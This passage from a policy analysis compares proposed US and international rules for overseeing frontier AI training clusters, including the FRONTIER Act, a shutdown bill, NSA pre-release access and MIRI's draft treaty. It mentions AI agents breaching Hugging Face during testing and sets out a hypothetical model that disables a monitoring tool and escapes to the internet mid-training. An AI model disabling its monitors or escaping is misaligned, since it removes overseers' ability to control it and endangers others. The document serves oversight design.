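The most detailed American proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) counted 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of company, each with the duties of the tiers below it as well as its own:

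- A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It must publish a report on each new model it releases and tell the Under Secretary about critical safety incidents.
- A large frontier developer has also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It must register, follow a published safety framework, hire a yearly auditor and report on risks from internal use.
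- A very large frontier developer has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. It must also hire a licensed "independent verification organisation".

The auditor would check whether a company follows its own framework, as in Illinois. The verifier would judge whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. Under the bill's standard for that judgment, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore defend a considerable risk of disaster by forecasting even larger benefits, and two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

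Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), verifiers would have much better access than the evaluators now inside OpenAI, who cannot read its internal messages. A company must give its verifier access to unredacted records, staff and systems on request. The verifier must report at least every six months and send each report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, so the company cannot edit it first. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary.

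The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and would not need a full finding. A final order would need written reasons and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. The developer could then go to court. Each violation could cost up to $10 million a day.

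An emergency order would also bind anyone who knows of it and acts together with the developer, so a data-centre owner that kept running a suspended job for its tenant would apparently violate the order too.

The bill defines a critical safety incident more broadly than California does. Loss of control over a model counts even if nobody is hurt, and the developer has 72 hours to report it instead of California's 15 days. Under the bill, OpenAI would probably have had to inform the Commerce Department by 23 July 2026, three days after it traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents.

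The FRONTIER Act would give officials little information about clusters. A large developer would register its names, offices, main owners and contacts, but not its data centres, chips or landlords. A cloud provider that trained no models of its own would not register. The Under Secretary could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, even if better methods let developers achieve the same results with less computing.

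The verifiers would also arrive late. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and existing companies would have a year after the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. Even if officials met their deadline and licensed a verifier immediately, a company could wait until about 18 months after enactment to hire one.

Most public criticism of the bill has concerned its limits on the states. As introduced, it would stop them from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers, and Trahan's office names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the target. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, said the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. AVERI, an AI auditing research institute, called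 the July version the strongest federal proposal to date in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, but it also wanted state laws to remain in force until their federal replacements were ready.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations. The act would let any member of the public, including an employee, report a safety incident confidentially. But this channel covers only incidents, so an employee who knows that the company misled its auditor may not be able to use it.

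On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would keep stricter state laws and override only weaker ones. A week later the bill text had not appeared, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, so the bill could lose its Republican author. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that another co-sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wants language on containing AI systems after the Hugging Face breach. That could make the bill apply more directly to clusters, since containment depends on how an operator isolates its machines and network.

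### A shutdown power, early access and a pause

Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems. After a serious incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defiance. The bill covers systems whose training cost more than $100 million in computing at US cloud prices. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, which is only an assumption, a cluster of 100,000 would get there in about three weeks:

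$100 million ÷ (100,000 chips × $2 per hour) = 500 hours, or about 21 days

For systems offered to others, however, the operator must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. A model still in training has earned nothing, so the government could not use this power to stop a training run. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill also excludes incidents in structured testing, and the Hugging Face breach began in a test of an unreleased model. Lieu and a Republican colleague introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that breach, but the bill might not have covered it.

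Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, S. 5061, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model at least 21 days before putting it on the market, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). The NSA would receive the model's parameters and the software needed to run it. It could recommend fixes, but the developer could ignore them and release the model on schedule. A developer that withheld access could be fined at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed on the market.

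Warner would define covered models by their capabilities instead of a compute threshold. A model is covered if it performs well, or someone could modify it to perform well, on tasks that pose serious risks to national security or public safety. A board at the National Institute of Standards and Technology would design the tests. This approach would include small but dangerous biological models, though developers could not be sure before training whether a model would qualify. Neither the NSA's tests nor the planned public register of models would cover a model that the company never releases.

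Warner's companion bill on data centres, S. 5054, covers the sites in more detail. King & Spalding reports that new facilities of 25 MW or more would have to file estimates of their water, electricity and backup power 180 days before opening. The bill would cancel any confidentiality agreement that prevented this disclosure, which would help residents in a dispute like the one in The Dalles. It names no federal agency to collect the fines, so enforcement could depend on whether each state was willing to take it on. The filings would cover all large data centres and would not reveal their chips or tenants.

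The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go furthest. It would bar companies from training or modifying systems above 10^25 operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. A ban on superintelligence would remain after that pause, and people who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, according to The Standard.

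The length of the pause would depend on politics as much as on safety. Senators could prolong it by refusing to confirm the department's leaders, or a president could by leaving posts empty. The clusters would keep running during the pause, because companies could still serve users with models they had already released. Inspectors would therefore have to distinguish training from inference at every large site, which nobody can yet do reliably without the operator's help.

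Crowell & Moring lists several bills that rely more on lawsuits and standards. The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, and Trahan's CLAIM Act would let people sue the developers or operators of AI agents that hack them. A company such as Hugging Face could then seek compensation without waiting for a regulator. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill to ban models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards exist.

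### An industry body, narrower rules and public machines

Leading AI companies have proposed regulating themselves through a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has reportedly discussed the idea with them. FINRA is a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers, examines the brokers and can fine or expel them. It can pay for specialists more easily than a government agency can, and AI specialists are scarce.

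But FINRA's authority comes from the state. Federal law requires most brokers to join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules and hears appeals. Without such a law, an AI body could discipline only companies that chose to remain members. Even with one, it might face constitutional problems. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage before the commission had reviewed the decision, because a private body may not exercise government power without supervision. An AI body that could halt a training run would need a similar public supervisor. No published terms specify whether cluster owners would have to join.

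The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, recommended a narrower programme in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* in August 2026. Fist, Khan and colleagues think AI systems may soon automate much of AI research, but are unsure whether deliberately slowing this down ("pacing") would do more good than harm. They look for measures that would be worthwhile even if the danger never materialised. Each measure must target only development that could do serious and irreversible harm, and must not slow the spread of existing AI. It should also cost little, avoid disadvantaging cautious laboratories and countries, and avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

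They would have Congress require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research, report incidents, and publish the documents that describe how their models should behave. They would also protect whistleblowers, but let companies decide what to publish about the science of AI and their progress in automating research. One bill they cite, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would cover models used only inside a company, including one that shows without prompting that it can greatly speed up AI research.

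If pacing became necessary, Fist and colleagues would set danger thresholds and give companies reasons to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or wider use of existing models. In a cluster, that could mean reassigning chips from one team to another. Satellites and electricity meters would not detect this, which is presumably one reason they also recommend investing in verification technology. They want to prepare early partly because they fear a public backlash could otherwise produce crude measures such as broad bans on new data centres.

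A government could also own a cluster and decide what runs on it. California's SB 53 set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public cloud for research, with a report due to the legislature by 1 January 2027. That part of the law depends on funding from the legislature, and whether the legislature has provided it is unconfirmed. At $35,000 per chip, the estimate for the first Colossus, 100,000 chips would cost $3.5 billion. A smaller cluster would still help universities test models independently and give officials practical experience of running one, but it would give them no authority over clusters owned by others.

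Belfield describes a much larger version, in which the United States and its allies would run a joint public-private project and eventually bring all frontier training into a few highly secure facilities. Governments would then oversee the training directly, but this would also concentrate the most powerful models in their hands, which is a risk for citizens who don't trust them.

### International agreements

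National rules can push developers to move their training abroad. To address this, Belfield proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear power and checks that countries are not diverting material to weapons. The AI agency would likewise spread the benefits of AI and monitor its safety. It would begin with joint testing by national AI institutes and later try out audits and inspections of data centres.

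In this design, the agency checks national regulators, who check the clusters. The agency's leverage would come from a "Secure Chips Agreement", which would allow only countries with a certified regime to import advanced chips. Existing US export controls would be a starting point for the agreement, but the leverage will shrink as China makes better chips. Belfield expects the system to take years or decades to build.

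Al Ramiah and colleagues, who include several independent researchers and an employee of the campaign group PauseAI, propose building limits into the supply of chips. Governments would license buyers, cap how many chips factories make and require hardware that blocks computing beyond a set amount. The paper compares the system to taxation, in which employers withhold tax in advance and auditors later look for underpayment. A chip licence would block forbidden runs, and inspections would look for any that were not blocked. Blocking runs in advance depends on hardware that does not yet exist in a reliable form.

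The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that considers superintelligence an extinction risk, has made the strictest detailed proposal. In November 2025 its researchers published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft for a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, restrict research that brings superintelligence closer, and require monitoring of every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips.

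Sixteen H100s need about 24 kW and, at 40% utilisation, would take almost five years to reach 10^24 FLOP:

10^24 FLOP ÷ (16 × 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s) = 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years

The limit of 16 chips is so low because cheaters could combine many small clusters, and because training methods keep improving. It would require an enormous register of clusters. The 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold by March 2026 could form up to about 1.26 million clusters of 16 chips, compared with about 200 at a threshold of 100,000 chips. Satellites cannot find clusters of 16 chips, so the monitors would depend on sales records and inspections. MIRI's researchers concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. In the United States, a formal treaty would also need the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting.

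The United States and China would have to lead oversight of these clusters, but they have agreed on little so far. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). The next exchange was due by November, but whether it took place is unconfirmed. Neither government is known to have promised to declare any clusters or admit inspectors. The incident channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, such as one country mistaking an attack by a company's runaway AI agents for one by the other country's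 military.

### One cluster under three designs

Suppose a cloud company opens a cluster of 100,000 H100s in Texas on 1 June. An AI developer that the FRONTIER Act would class as very large rents all of it and begins a run of 2 × 10^26 operations that day. At 40% utilisation, the run will pass 10^26 operations at the end of June and finish in late July. On 21 June, during a reinforcement learning exercise, the model switches off a monitoring tool and gets onto the internet.

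With a register and licences for training runs, officials would have known about the cluster before it opened, because the cloud company would have declared the site and its tenant. The developer would have submitted a safety case and received approval. If the licence required the developer to report such an escape, the regulator could suspend the run within days and send an inspector to the declared site. The design is weakest at the approval stage, because the regulator would have had to judge in May how a model that did not yet exist would behave.

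Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would know about the developer but might not know the cluster exists. By 21 June the run has used only about 7 × 10^25 operations. The bill shares the "was trained" wording of California's law, so the developer could argue that it has nothing to report until the run passes 10^26. If it does report, it must do so by 24 June. A provisional order issued on 26 June could last until 10 August, which is longer than the run has left. The order would also bind the cloud company, but the company could rent the chips to somebody else the next day.

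Under MIRI's draft agreement, the run would have become illegal about seven hours after it started:

10^24 FLOP ÷ (4 × 10^19 FLOP/s) = 25,000 seconds, or about 7 hours

Monitors would already have been watching the cluster, which could lawfully serve users with existing models. If the monitors had recognised the forbidden training in time, the escape would not have happened, but the model's benefits would also have been lost.

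### Objections and replies

Officials who can stop a training run could use that power against companies they dislike. The government's changing demands over Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 make this a realistic worry. The FRONTIER Act would give the final decision to the Commerce Secretary, a political appointee, even if the Under Secretary for AI Security disagrees. Supporters can reply that the current situation is worse, since the export controls on Fable 5 had no fixed time limit or clear standard. The bill would narrow federal officials' discretion by making its procedure the only way they could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. However, a 45-day suspension could still seriously harm a company before a judge ruled on it.

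Oversight can also fail if companies come to control the people who check them. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would choose and pay their own verifiers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks similarly paid the agencies that rated their securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later collapsed. The bill requires verifiers to be independent of the AI industry, and the Under Secretary could revoke their licences. But it also protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits, which removes one reason to be careful. This protection may be meant to attract verifiers who would otherwise refuse the work because a single mistake could bring a billion-dollar claim. The Under Secretary could reduce developers' control over verifiers by assigning them, but the bill does not provide for this.

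A central register would attract spies. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen personnel records on about 21.5 million people from one of its agencies. Epoch AI already publishes the location and estimated size of many of the largest clusters, so that part of a register would be less sensitive. Details of tenants, security arrangements and links between sites would be more useful to an attacker, so officials could store them separately or leave them out. The U.S. House of Representatives' text restricts incident reports to staff who need to see them. The Secure AI Act carries a greater risk because it would give the government the models themselves. In 2017 hackers published some of the NSA's own hacking tools, and criminals used one of them in the WannaCry attack that year. Testing a model on the developer's premises would avoid making another copy.

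Many opponents of oversight fear that rules would let China catch up. The strength of this objection depends on how much delay a rule causes. In March 2025, by the count of Pilz and colleagues, the United States had about five times China's computing performance. If China's capacity doubled every nine months and America's did not grow, China would need about 21 months to catch up. This crude estimate ignores the quality of models and the chips China might buy abroad. But it suggests that a quarterly form or a 21-day wait would hardly affect the American lead, whereas an open-ended American pause might. Advocates of a pause therefore have good reason to want a treaty that also binds China, though no such treaty is close.

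Companies could also challenge these laws under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which limits the government's power to compel speech. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts have been more lenient about requirements to disclose factual, uncontroversial information in commercial settings. A count of chips fits that description much better than a published opinion on whether a model could cause a catastrophe. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. In December 2025, xAI sued California over a law that requires developers to publish information about their training data, arguing that it compelled speech and took trade secrets. The outcome of that case is unconfirmed. A requirement to report confidentially to a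 regulator would probably be easier to defend than one to report publicly.

Inspections raise a separate problem under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first. A cloud provider's customer list is fairly similar to a guest register. The court has allowed surprise inspections without a warrant in a few closely regulated industries, such as firearms and mining, but AI may not qualify. A law could avoid most of this problem by letting inspectors obtain an administrative warrant, which usually requires a reasonable inspection plan but not evidence of a crime. Inspectors would lose some surprise, but companies would find it hard to hide a weeks-long training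 run in a day.

Finally, some critics doubt that the risk justifies any of this oversight. No AI model is known to have caused a disaster on the scale these bills describe, and Fist and colleagues, who support some new rules, say it is unclear how far automated research will speed up AI or whether it will pose severe risks. This doubt is a much stronger objection to some designs than to others. BIS expected its 2024 reporting rule to take 5,000 hours a year. At $200 an hour, that would cost the whole industry $1 million a year, so even a small chance of spotting a serious danger early could justify the rule. A pause would delay models that might bring large benefits, so its supporters need much stronger evidence that those models are dangerous.
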